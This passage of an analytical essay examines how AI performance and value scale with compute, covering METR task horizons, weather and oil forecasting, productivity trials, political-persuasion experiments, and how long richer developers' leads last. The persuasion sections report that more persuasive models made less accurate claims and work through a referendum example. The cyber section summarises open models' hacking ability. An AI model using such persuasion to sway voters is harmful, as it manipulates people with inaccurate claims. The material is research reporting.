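Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, together with the longer chains of thought it makes useful, probably accounts for a large part of the difference. In the experiments by Sinha and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3, carried out more than 100 steps, while V3 carried out a handful. Better tools for running programs and recovering from failed attempts presumably also helped with METR's tasks. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January figures, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share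 of spending on compute. If the reported 3.6 months is right, growth had not slowed by November 2026.

### Steady failure or one hard step

The step formula also predicts how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. In *The Scaling Series*, Ord proposed that an AI agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute a person would need for the task. The success rate then decays exponentially with task length, and the 50% horizon is its half-life. A task twice as long as the horizon has a 25% chance of success, and one three times as long has a 12.5% chance. Ord found that this one-parameter model fitted METR's original data well.

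The AI researcher Jacob Hilton suggested an alternative in *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*. Longer tasks contain more steps, but they are also more likely to contain a very hard one. In his model, the task and the AI system each draw random numbers, as in the toy model from Hex, and the system succeeds if it draws the highest. If the task's number of draws is proportional to its length, t, and h is the 50% horizon, the chance of success is

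h / (h + t)

The task is in effect an opponent whose Bradley–Terry strength is its length. Doubling the horizon adds 120 Elo, and a tenfold rise each year adds 400 Elo a year, compared with about 50 a year that chess programs used to gain. The exponent that Whitfill and colleagues measured corresponds to about 55 Elo per doubling of training compute, a little less than in Connect Four.

| Task length, as a multiple of the 50% horizon | Success, Ord's model | Success, Hilton's model |
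|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 99.3% | 99.0% |
| 1/10 | 93% | 91% |
| 1/4 | 84% | 80% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 6% | 20% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9% |

The two models are hard to tell apart on short tasks and differ most on tasks much longer than the horizon, so METR's new long tasks could help decide between them. An older system with a four-hour horizon should complete almost no 40-hour tasks if Ord is right, and about one in eleven if Hilton is.

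METR calculates the 50% and 80% horizons from the same fitted curve, so the ratio between them reflects only how steep that curve is and isn't a separate test. Ord's model predicts a ratio of 3.1 and Hilton's predicts 4, while GPT-5's was 5.5. Hilton's model predicts a steepness of 1 on his scale. He found values between 0.71 and 1.13 for 14 AI models, mostly below 1, and suggested that noise in the measured task lengths had flattened the curves. A steepness of 0.8 would give a ratio of 5.7.

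Nguyen and Fithian reanalyzed METR's data and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI systems as tasks taking 30 minutes, which is a problem for both models. If a system succeeds on 90% of 2-minute tasks, Ord's model predicts that it will succeed on only 21% of 30-minute tasks, and Hilton's predicts 38%. Outside that range, difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time. Progressing from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than progressing from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. However, when Nguyen and Fithian measured ability directly instead of converting it to minutes, the overall trend looked almost the same as METR's.

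When the same system repeated the same task, 83% of the sets of runs were unanimous, meaning all successes or all failures. If the runs were independent, with the success rates that the standard curve predicts, about 60% would be. So a system tends to fail a particular task either every time or never, because of something about the task and not simply because of chance errors that could occur in any minute.

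This fits a single hard step better than a constant failure rate. Suppose the task's numbers in Hilton's model stay the same from run to run while the system draws new ones. On tasks exactly as long as the horizon, eight runs would be unanimous 22% of the time, compared with 0.8% if each run were a coin toss. But a version of Ord's model with a different failure rate for each task could also produce unanimous results. A record of where each run failed would be more informative, because a constant failure rate should scatter the failures through the task, while a hard step should stop most runs at the same place.

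A system usually either always succeeds at a task or always fails, which also limits how much repeated attempts can help, even with a reliable checker.

Hilton notes that Ord's model leaves out recovery from small errors, and that his own leaves out failures on steps easier than the hardest one. Ord called his model a first approximation for others to improve on. He thought a more natural model would have the system face a series of challenges of varying difficulty and have to pass them all. His constant failure rate is the special case in which every challenge is equally hard.

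### The cost of a longer task

METR's chart shows the length of tasks but not the cost of running the systems, and Ord argues that rising costs may explain part of the trend. He writes that over about seven years, the number of parameters in the models grew by a factor of 4,000 and the number of tokens they generate per task by a factor of about 100,000.

Multiplying the two gives 400 million times as many operations per task, though this is too high for models that use only some of their parameters for each token. Over the same seven years, a horizon that doubles every seven months grows about 4,000-fold. The cost of an operation would therefore have had to fall 100,000-fold, or about fivefold every year, for AI work to cost the same per hour of human work it replaces. Ord acknowledges that researchers have found massive efficiencies, but thinks it quite plausible that the cost of the best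 performance has still risen exponentially.

His objection depends on whether costs per task grow faster than horizons. If both triple each year, an AI system's cost stays at the same multiple of a person's wages for the same task. If costs grow tenfold while horizons triple, that multiple more than triples each year, and a system that started at a tenth of a person's cost would be more expensive than the person within two years. The chart would still show steady progress, even though fewer and fewer of the longest tasks were worth giving to a machine.

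## Weather forecasts, office work and persuasion

Degrees of forecast error, minutes of working time and changed opinions are easier to put a value on than rating points. Researchers have measured how all three change with compute, and the returns are again roughly logarithmic.

### Weather, proteins and oil

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected records from five fields and fitted a straight line in each to performance against the logarithm of computing power. Two of the fields were chess and Go, where a tenfold increase in compute was associated with about 240 more Elo points. The other three have practical outcomes.

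| Field | Measure | Gain per tenfold compute | Variation explained by compute | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | error of a three-day temperature forecast | 0.33°F less | 94% | 22 |
| Protein folding | match with the real structure, from 0 to 100 | 6.7 points | 87% | 5 |
| Oil exploration | BP's success rate in exploratory offshore wells | 43 percentage points | 85% | 33 |

A weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes and calculates how each one affects its neighbours. Halving the size of the boxes in all three dimensions takes eight times the computation. Small differences in the starting conditions can grow into large ones, so forecasters run the model many times with slightly different starting points, which can multiply the work by another 50 to 100. At NOAA, the American weather agency, the average error of a three-day forecast fell from 5.8°F in 1972 to 3.0°F in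 2017.

A gain of a third of a degree can also be measured in days of warning. The fitted lines for three-day and five-day forecasts have the same slope and are 0.94°F apart, and closing that gap takes about 700 times the compute. NOAA's computing power grew that much in roughly 16 years, so its five-day forecasts became as accurate as its three-day forecasts had been 16 years earlier. Each extra day of warning took about 26 times the compute.

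Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that weather forecasts are worth $31.5 billion a year to the United States. The estimate covers all forecasts together, so it doesn't measure the value of improving their accuracy by another third of a degree.

The protein result is much less certain. Almost no research teams reported how much compute they used, and about 200 papers yielded only five usable data points. The 95% range for the slope runs from about 2 to 11 points. Two of the five systems were versions of DeepMind's AlphaFold, which also introduced new methods, so the slope probably includes some gains that came from better algorithms rather than more compute.

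Oil companies send sound waves into the ground and calculate the structure of the rock from the echoes. With three-dimensional models of the rock, about 70% of wells succeed, compared with 30% to 35% without them. Raising the success rate from 35% to 70% cuts the number of wells drilled per success from 2.9 to 1.4. An onshore well costs roughly $5 million to $8 million, so the models save $7 million to $12 million per successful well.

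The figure of 43 points per tenfold increase in compute is harder to believe. Thompson and colleagues had planned to study four companies, but two had too little data and they didn't trust the records of a third, which left only BP. BP's computing power grew 200,000-fold between 1999 and 2020, and at that rate its success rate would have risen by 228 percentage points, which is impossible. The calculation offsets this gain with an estimated loss of 14 points a year as the easy sites run out. Compute rose steadily over time, so the data can barely separate the two effects, and a company that bought a computer ten times as powerful should not expect 43 more successes per hundred wells.

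Across all five fields, compute explained between 49% and 94% of the variation in performance. These percentages measure only how closely the results follow a line based on compute. Satellites and forecasting methods also improved over those decades, and a line fitted to compute alone attributes to compute the effects of anything that improved alongside it. Thompson and colleagues explicitly count the new algorithms needed to use bigger computers as part of compute's contribution.

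They give two reasons for a causal reading. NOAA tests the value of a faster computer before buying it, for example by letting a one-hour calculation run for two hours. Organisations have also kept paying for much more expensive machines, and they probably wouldn't if the machines didn't help. Both are good evidence that compute improves results, but neither shows that it caused half or more of the historical improvement.

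### Why a tiny effect can add up

Thompson and colleagues also fitted power laws to the same data and found exponents between 0.02 and 0.11, which means that one per cent more compute improves the result by about a tenth of a per cent at best. For comparison, economists put the exponent for physical capital, such as buildings and machinery, at 0.25 to 0.4 in national output.

An input's contribution to progress depends on its exponent and how fast it grows. Compute has an exponent of about 0.036 for three-day forecasts, and NOAA's computing power grew by 51% a year, so the error fell by about 1.5% a year. If physical capital has an exponent of 0.3 and grows by 3% a year, it adds 0.9% a year to output. Compute's exponent is about an eighth as large, but compute grows 17 times as fast, so it contributes more.

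By 2017 NOAA's computers could perform roughly a million billion operations a second. Adding another billion operations a second would have reduced the forecast error by about one seven-millionth of a degree. But computing power had grown tenfold about eight times since 1972, and at 0.33°F for each tenfold increase, that growth accounts for 2.7°F of the 2.8°F improvement.

This was affordable because computation kept getting cheaper. If prices stopped falling, each further third of a degree would cost ten times as much as the last. Thompson and colleagues expect progress in many fields to slow as cheaper chips become harder to make.

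### Translators, consultants and analysts

In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024), Ali Merali, an economist at Yale, tested how a language model's training compute affects the people who use it. Merali recruited 300 professional translators to translate short English texts into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. Each translator worked either alone or with one of 13 models. Three experienced translators graded the translations out of seven, and participants earned a bonus for grades of six or more.

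Translators took ten minutes on average to translate a text without AI and just under seven with it. Among those who had access to a model, each tenfold increase in training compute was associated with 12.3% less time per text, a grade 0.25 points higher, and 16.1% higher earnings per minute, including bonuses. Translators who had been slow on an earlier test without AI saved 21.1% of their time per tenfold increase, while the faster ones saved 4.9%.

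If each tenfold increase in compute cuts the remaining time by 12.3%, halving the time takes about 200,000 times the compute. A single 12.3% cut still saves nearly an hour of an eight-hour day, and a developer trains the model only once for all its users. If the larger model costs an extra $1 billion to train and saves each user $20 a day over 200 working days a year, the savings from 250,000 users would cover the extra training cost in one year, before counting the cost of running the model.

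In a second paper, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) tested over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers on longer tasks, such as revising a report or analysing an experiment. The tasks took about 25 minutes without AI. Participants again worked alone or with one of 13 models, and a grade of five or more out of seven doubled their pay.

A tenfold increase in training compute was associated with about 6% less time, but this estimate is very imprecise. If compute had no effect, there would be about a 31% chance of a result at least this large. The effect of a model's release date was clearer, with each year of progress saving about 8% of the time. Merali attributes 56% of that saving to compute and the rest to better algorithms. This split depends on the imprecise estimate for compute, so the true shares could be very different.

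When the models did the analytical and writing tasks alone, a tenfold increase in compute raised their quality grades by 0.51 points, and the best models averaged more than six out of seven. People working without AI averaged 3.5. People working with AI averaged about 4.35 whichever model they had, so the extra compute didn't improve the work they handed in. They improved on the weakest models' answers and made the strongest models' answers worse. Someone with one of the best models could usually have doubled their pay by submitting its answer unchanged, but many evidently didn't.

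Merali estimates that better models could raise American productivity by about 20% over a decade. He multiplies the share of tasks exposed to AI (19.9%) by labour's share of their cost (57%) and by an average productivity gain of 175%. The first two figures put the affected labour at about 11% of the economy's costs. But a worker who becomes 175% more productive needs 64% less time for the same work, which would save only about 7% of total costs. The estimate also depends on the 8% yearly time saving continuing and extending to every exposed occupation.

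Both experiments used short, self-contained tasks. Participants in the second had only a chat window, without the tools current systems use to work with files and programs. They gained much less from AI on tasks that took several steps in other software. Neither experiment shows how AI affects projects that take weeks, or how it affects wages and prices once everyone has the same model.

### One message or a conversation

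Persuasion can also be measured in a practical unit, the percentage points by which people's agreement with a policy changes. In persuasion experiments, participants rate their agreement from 0 to 100, and researchers compare those exposed to a persuasive AI with a control group.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 24 language models write 720 messages on ten American political issues for an experiment with almost 26,000 people. A message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.8 points, and one from a model with ten times as many parameters moved it about 2.9 points more. The researchers first reported the work in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (2024) and then published it as *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (2025).

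That is the return to model size. The return to compute also depends on how much text each model learned from. If the amount of text stays the same, a model ten times as large takes ten times the compute. If the text grows in proportion to model size, as Hoffmann and colleagues recommended, it takes a hundred times the compute, and the gain from each tenfold increase in compute halves to about 1.5 points.

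The larger models' advantage may come from better meeting basic requirements: being coherent, staying on topic and arguing for the intended side. When Hackenburg and colleagues scored each message on these and adjusted for the scores, model size no longer made a clear difference. The best models already had perfect scores, so the team expected little further gain from size, at least for single messages.

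Models had more room to improve in conversations. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments in which nearly 77,000 British adults discussed politics with one of 19 models. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message from it. Across all models, a tenfold increase in training compute added 1.59 points to persuasiveness, with a 95% range of 1.07 to 2.13.

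The team gave a set of open models identical post-training, the further training that teaches a model to converse, to isolate the effect of scale. Ten times as much compute added 1.83 points among these models, but only 0.32 among models with their developers' own post-training, where the true figure could easily be zero.

Post-training can outweigh a large difference in scale. Two versions of GPT-4o, released in August 2024 and March 2025, were about the same size, but the later one was 3.5 points more persuasive. At 1.59 points per tenfold increase in compute, a developer would need about 160 times the compute to gain as much from scale alone.

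Selecting the best reply also helped. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict which replies would change people's minds, then had the first model write at least 12 candidates at each turn and send the best one. This added 2.3 points for open models but used at least 12 times the inference compute. With this method, a model with 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop, was as persuasive as the August version of GPT-4o. Simply telling a model to use facts and evidence added about as much as selecting replies did.

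The models that made the most factual claims tended to be the most persuasive and the least accurate. When the March version of GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

### Debate champions and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading models with 56 debaters and a group of professional canvassers. The debaters, who included four world champions, helped choose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations.

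| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters spent about eight hours studying their old conversations and what the AI would have written in their place. They improved slightly, though this could be due to chance.

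The AI's main advantage was speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made it write at the debaters' length and pace, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

This restriction cut the AI's factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12 and reduced its effect on opinion by 4.2 points. Hackenburg and colleagues found that persuasion rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of claims. If the claims caused the whole difference, each doubling of their number added about 2.6 points. But other things changed along with the number of claims, and the team did not measure how these results varied with training compute.

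The effects faded substantially. In the 2025 study, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the comparison with experts, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

The AI also raised more money than the canvassers did. Participants had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. A conversation with the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for a conversation with a canvasser. When the researchers offered participants another £1 about four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on donations.

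### A close vote

Suppose a million people are about to vote in a referendum, and one side trails by 495,000 to 505,000. It needs just over 5,000 voters to switch. Suppose also that every voter talks to that side's AI, and that each point of persuasion wins over 1% of them. Training the AI with ten times as much compute adds 1.59 points, or 15,900 votes. That gain would look tiny on a chart, but it would be enough for the side to win clearly.

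But few people will argue about politics with a chatbot for 15 minutes unless they are paid. If 5% of the voters do, or 50,000 people, the tenfold increase in compute adds only about 800 votes and the side still loses. Having any persuasive AI matters more than having a larger one. A full effect of 12.9 points would win 6,450 votes among those 50,000 people, enough to change the result if they voted the same day. If they voted a month later and 40% of the effect remained, the gain would be 2,580 votes, which is too few.

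*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) estimates that chatbots cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. At those prices, persuading 5,000 voters would cost $240,000 to $370,000 instead of $500,000, which is a useful saving but not a revolutionary one.

A change of opinion also doesn't necessarily change a vote, since somebody who moves from 60 to 70 on the scale was already a supporter. In the comparison with experts, 48% of those who had opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI, but they answered a survey minutes later, with no rival campaign to win them back.

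People's actions may depend on different things from their opinions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked participants to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Conversations with AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that gained the most signatures. In the second experiment, arguing from information about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting people to sign. The extra signatures came mainly from people who already agreed with the petition. A campaign might therefore gain more by getting its supporters to vote than by converting opponents. The 1.59 points measured for opinions may also be a poor guide to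 how much compute adds to turnout.

If opposing sides reach the same voters with equally good AI, their effects may cancel out. A side with ten times the training compute might keep a 1.59-point lead, but its rival could close that gap with better post-training or by choosing among several replies.

A rival can also attack the AI's credibility, which takes very little compute. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) describes an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to correct people's mistaken beliefs about economic policy. A short message saying that ChatGPT was biased against their party reduced its effect by 28%. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a general warning that doesn't mention party can also help protect people from being persuaded. If a 28% reduction applied to the referendum,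 the 6,450 votes won on the day would fall to about 4,640, and the side with the AI would lose.

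## Whether a bigger compute budget keeps its lead

A richer developer can train models with more compute than its rivals can, but the rivals' models improve too, because cheaper chips and better algorithms eventually reach everybody. How long the richer developer's lead lasts depends partly on the scale used to measure it.

Suppose two developers start with equal compute and the poorer one spends the same amount every year. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) estimates that each year a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computation and better algorithms make that computation 2.8 times as effective. The poorer developer's effective compute therefore grows about fourfold a year. The richer developer also multiplies its spending by about 3.6 each year, so its effective compute grows about 14-fold. Rounding 14 up to 16 makes the arithmetic easier, because 16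 is the square of 4.

### The gap on three curves

The table shows the gap between the two developers on three measures. Both start with 10²⁰ operations, which Gundlach and colleagues price at about $1,000.

| Years | Gap in loss (nats) | Gap in a score that gains 10 points per tenfold compute | Gap in log log compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 | 6 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 18 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 60 | 0.21 |
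| 20 | 0.01 | 120 | 0.32 |
| 100 | practically 0 | 602 | 0.56 |
| Limit | 0 | none | 0.69 |

The loss column uses a version of Hoffmann's law in which the reducible loss is 1,070 × C^(−0.155), or 0.85 nats at the start. Each year the poorer developer's reducible loss falls to 81% of its previous value. If x is the fraction left after some number of years, the richer developer has x² left, and the gap is

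0.85 × (x − x²)

The gap is largest when x is one half, after about 3.2 years. It then shrinks, because the richer developer has little loss left to remove while the poorer one is still reducing its own.

The ratio of the richer developer's compute to the other developer's quadruples every year. Each factor of four is worth 6 points on the logarithmic score, so the gap in scores grows by 6 points a year forever.

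The log log curve falls between these cases. The natural logarithm of the poorer developer's compute starts at 46 and rises by 1.39 a year, while the richer developer's rises by 2.77. The ratio of the two logarithms approaches 2, so the gap between the developers on the log log curve levels off at ln 2, or 0.69.

### Meek and mighty measures

Fogelson and colleagues generalized this pattern in July 2026. They call a measure "meek" if the gap between two developers eventually shrinks to zero whenever both grow their compute exponentially, however different their growth rates. Any other measure is "mighty". They assume only that performance is a smooth function of compute and never falls as compute rises.

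Every measure with a maximum is meek. Both developers climb the same curve towards the same ceiling, so the distance between them must vanish.

A measure without a maximum is meek only if it grows more slowly than log log compute. The reason is easiest to see on a chart with log log compute on the horizontal axis. The two developers end up a fixed distance apart on that axis, 0.69 in the example. The vertical gap is that distance multiplied by the average slope of the curve between them, so it closes only if the slope falls to zero. (The proof requires the slope to settle into steadily rising or steadily falling. This excludes curves that keep alternating between long flat stretches and sudden jumps.)

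Very few useful measures grow that slowly without having a maximum. The square root of log log compute does grow that slowly and has no maximum, but it's hard to think of anything practical that follows it. So in practice, the theorem mostly separates bounded measures from unbounded ones.

How far a model with a fixed compute budget falls behind the frontier depends on what its user needs. Fogelson and colleagues imagine two software engineers. One checks an AI agent's code every few hours and wants fewer mistakes in each stretch of work, while the other wants the agent to complete the longest possible task. Their example uses METR's older trend, in which time horizons double every seven months, and a fixed-budget model that matches the frontier at GPT-4's release in March 2023. By their formulas, ten years later the frontier model would succeed on 99.97% of one-hour tasks and the fixed-budget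 model on 97%. Their 50% time horizons would be about 14,000 hours and 67 hours, a roughly 200-fold difference. These are stylised estimates, not forecasts.

The theorem also gives no date for convergence. In the same example, the gap on one-hour tasks widens to about 34 percentage points in late 2026 before it narrows. If compute grew as a power of time instead of exponentially, the same measures would be meek, but convergence would take much longer.

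Both developers must also be on the same curve. A company that keeps its best algorithms or data secret slows its rivals down, and if none of its progress ever reached them, they might stop catching up. Gundlach and colleagues also assume that models learn to predict a fixed body of human text. They are unsure whether their argument holds for models trained with reinforcement learning or on data they generate themselves.

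### The same lead in a contest

In a contest, the developer with the bigger compute budget can match its rival on one measure and far outperform it on another. Suppose both developers build game programs that gain 500 Elo per tenfold increase in compute, as in Hex, and both programs play against a third that keeps the compute they started with.

| Years | Poorer developer's share against the old program | Richer developer's share against the old program | Richer developer's share against the poorer |
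|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 85% | 97% | 85% |
| 2 | 97% | 99.9% | 97% |
| 3 | 99.5% | 99.997% | 99.5% |

By the third year, either new program would work equally well for someone who only wanted to beat the old one. But when the two new programs play each other, the richer developer's program scores almost every point.

If the richer developer always had exactly ten times its rival's compute, it would take about 95% of the points every year, because only the ratio of the two budgets matters.

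This conclusion depends heavily on the slope. At 20 Elo per doubling of compute, a program with ten times its opponent's compute scores only 59% of the points. It also depends on the programs still having room to improve. Once both play perfectly, extra compute no longer gives an advantage, as happened in Hex.

The theorem applies only to functions of one budget, so it doesn't cover a developer's share of points against a changing rival, which depends on two. It also doesn't cover rewards for rank, such as a government contract for the best-scoring model. The developer with the bigger budget can win such a reward every year, even as the difference in scores shrinks towards zero. A small increase in compute can also let the second-placed developer take the whole reward.

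Random error in a buyer's test gives the poorer developer some chance of being chosen, but the buyer can reduce that error by testing for longer. Gundlach and colleagues have a formula for how much text an ideal observer would need to pick the better of two language models with 95% confidence. It gives about 13 tokens when the gap in loss is 0.21 nats, and about 230 tokens when it is 0.0114 nats, the gap after 20 years in the table of loss gaps. A real buyer would need more text, but even a gap that has nearly closed can determine who wins a contract.

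### When value is a power of compute

Most customers pay for what a model does for them and not for its rank, so the value of a higher score matters as well. Suppose each tenfold increase in compute adds b points to a score, and each point multiplies the value of the model by a factor g. A tenfold increase then multiplies value by g^b. Value is therefore a power of compute:

V = k × C^β, where β = b × log₁₀ g

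Exponential value cancels out the logarithm, just as converting Elo to Bradley–Terry strength does. But the result can still show diminishing returns.

| Exponent β | Value after 10 times the compute | Value after 1,000 times | Value per unit of compute after 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 32 times | about 1/32 of the original |
| 0.8 | 6.3 times | 251 times | about 1/4 |
| 1.0 | 10 times | 1,000 times | unchanged |
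| 1.2 | 16 times | 3,981 times | 4 times |

Returns to compute increase only when the exponent β is greater than 1. If compute has a constant price and β is below 1, the most profitable budget is a fraction β of the value the developer can collect. If β is 0.5, for example, the developer should spend half its revenue on compute. If β is above 1, each extra dollar earns more than the last, so the developer should spend as much as it can raise.

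In *Three Observations*, Altman (2025) claimed that value grows faster than exponentially as models improve. If the factor g keeps growing without limit as they improve, β rises too and must eventually pass 1, however few points a tenfold increase in compute adds. If g is constant, β might never reach 1. Altman didn't measure g, so the essay doesn't show which case applies.

A developer also collects only part of the "socioeconomic value" Altman was writing about. His second observation was that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months. This is good for society, but it makes it harder for a developer to recover what it spent on reaching that level. If a rival sells something almost as good for a tenth of the price, customers will pay extra only for the difference, so a model could be worth trillions to its users and still earn its developer very little.

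Investment can keep growing for a while even if revenue grows more slowly than spending. Suppose a developer's latest model earns five times what it cost, and β is 0.8. Each tenfold increase in spending multiplies revenue by only 6.3, so the ratio of revenue to cost falls from 5 to 3.2, then to 2.0 and then to 1.3. A fourth increase would bring the ratio below 1, and the developer would lose money.

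Ord attached a similar condition to his suggestion that financial returns might scale much better than measures of quality. In the Forethought essay, he wrote that scaling could continue if each system earned enough profit to pay for training the next, until energy, chips or data ran short. The leading companies' heavy spending is only weak evidence of increasing returns, since they would also spend heavily if they merely expected such returns or feared losing to a rival.

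An exponent above 1 couldn't last forever, because customers have limited incomes. Revenue would eventually become the kind of bounded measure that favours poorer developers. Fogelson and colleagues point out that slower revenue growth could also stop the richer developer from increasing its compute so quickly, which would narrow the compute gap.

### How far behind open models are

Open-weight models, which anybody can download and run, offer a partial test of these ideas because their developers generally spend less on training than the leading developers of closed models do.

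A lag in months has an advantage over a gap in points, because it doesn't depend on the scale. Converting Elo to strength, or accuracy to error, doesn't change the date when one model matched another. In the example with fourfold and 16-fold growth, the poorer developer takes two years to reach what the richer one reached in one, and 20 years to reach what the richer one reached in ten, so its lag grows by six months every year.

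At the growth rates Fogelson and colleagues assume, a fixed-budget developer that was level with the leader in March 2023 would have been about 17 months behind by May 2026. Open models have stayed closer than that. Epoch AI compared the best open model on each day from January to May 2026 with earlier leaders on its capabilities index. The open models were four months behind on average, or six if catching up required a strictly higher score. The average gap was 8 index points, with a 90% range of 7 to 11. Epoch's previous estimate, in October 2025, was three months and about 7 points.

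Many open-weight developers are large companies with growing budgets, so they are not "meek" in the theorem's sense. They may also learn from the leaders' models. According to Epoch's estimates, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148 points in January 2026 with 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations of training compute. OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored 150 less than six months earlier with about 11 times as much. If better algorithms reduce the compute needed 2.8-fold a year, they would account for a saving of only about 1.6-fold in that time. The rest could come from training on the outputs of stronger models, from tuning for public tests, or from errors in the estimates. Epoch calls its compute figure for GPT-5 speculative.

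Epoch warns that its method may understate the lag. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, and closed companies don't always release their best models. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* found that public benchmarks understated the gap by almost a factor of two. However, private testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, and poor hosting may make the models look worse than they are.

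Short-term trends in how far open models lag the closed frontier are easy to misread. In June 2026, Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* extrapolated results on one index and projected that the gap would close on that date. The same post found that the average lag across 18 benchmarks had been flat at just under five months. When the date arrived, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. Open models can still win on individual tests. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro beat GPT-6 Astra on a financial research benchmark.

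AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts open models four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking skills in mid-2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The open model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released four months earlier on short tasks, but on a 32-step simulated network attack it only matched one released almost seven months earlier. Open models may lag further on longer tasks if they are less reliable at each step, though AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

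AISI also warned that its result didn't predict whether open models would repeat the most recent jumps by closed ones. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes a later test by AISI and its American counterpart, in which Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but could not complete the hardest stages of exploiting flaws in Chrome.

For some dangers, a few months' lead is useful only as time to prepare. If a model can do serious harm once it reaches a certain level of skill, a cheaper model will probably reach that level later, and nobody can recall an open model after its release. Fogelson and colleagues argue that limiting a rival's access to chips would then delay a dangerous ability without preventing it. Limits could have a lasting effect where the outcome depends on staying ahead, as in an attack on a network whose defenders are also improving.

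### Prices and revenue

Customers can catch up faster than poorer developers because they don't have to train the models they use. Gundlach and colleagues use the slowest of several estimates, in which the price of a given level of ability falls ninefold a year. They infer that a customer with a fixed budget can run a model nine times as large each year. If developers increase training text in proportion to model size, that model has 81 times the training compute, far more than the richer developer's 14-fold growth. The customer therefore eventually reaches the best model available.

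They found some support in the results of a hard multiple-choice exam, on which models priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens had moved much closer to the best scores. But an exam has a maximum score, so the gap would have to close eventually even if the best models kept improving in other ways.

Prices also vary widely between models of similar ability. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI estimated a cost of $15.17 per task for Claude Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2. The difference was larger between Claude Opus 4.5, at $12.50, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, at $0.28. Customers may choose the more expensive model for its performance on harder tasks, or for its speed, security or support, so price is a poor measure of what extra ability is worth.

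Many customers seem to want a model that is merely good enough. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* summarises an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, which judged that open models had reached that level by July 2026. The article also cites figures from OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many models. Chinese models, which include most of the strongest open ones, accounted for 4.5% of companies' token use there in early 2025 and 63% in the first week of July 2026. Their share of spending was probably lower, since their tokens tend to be cheaper, and OpenRouter's customers may not be typical.

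Leading closed companies were nevertheless earning much more than before. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts Anthropic's annual recurring revenue above $65 billion in August, but notes that open models can now do many of the tasks that brought in that revenue. *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that the largest cloud companies' capital expenditure has quadrupled since GPT-4's release, growing about 50% a year.

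Revenue can grow in proportion to compute even if the model doesn't improve. A company that sells twice as many answers from the same model needs about twice the inference compute and earns about twice the revenue, which gives an exponent of about 1. Dividing the growth in revenue by the growth in compute is therefore not a reliable way to estimate β. For OpenAI this calculation gives about 1, which Ord thought too neat to be cause and effect.

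If customers are waiting for capacity, another data centre will bring in more money even if its owner never trains a better model. That may be part of what Altman meant in a September 2025 post, *Abundant Intelligence*, when he called more compute "the literal key to increasing revenue", since he was writing about compute for running models as well as training them. Epoch has since estimated that demand for tokens is growing much faster than supply.

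Revenue also pays for compute, so causation runs in both directions, as Ord suspected. Over the same years, developers improved their algorithms, launched new products and hired sales staff, while customers learned what the models were good for. Any of these could raise revenue without more training compute. Competition can also hide the effect of compute, since a developer may have to train a much better model just to keep its existing customers.

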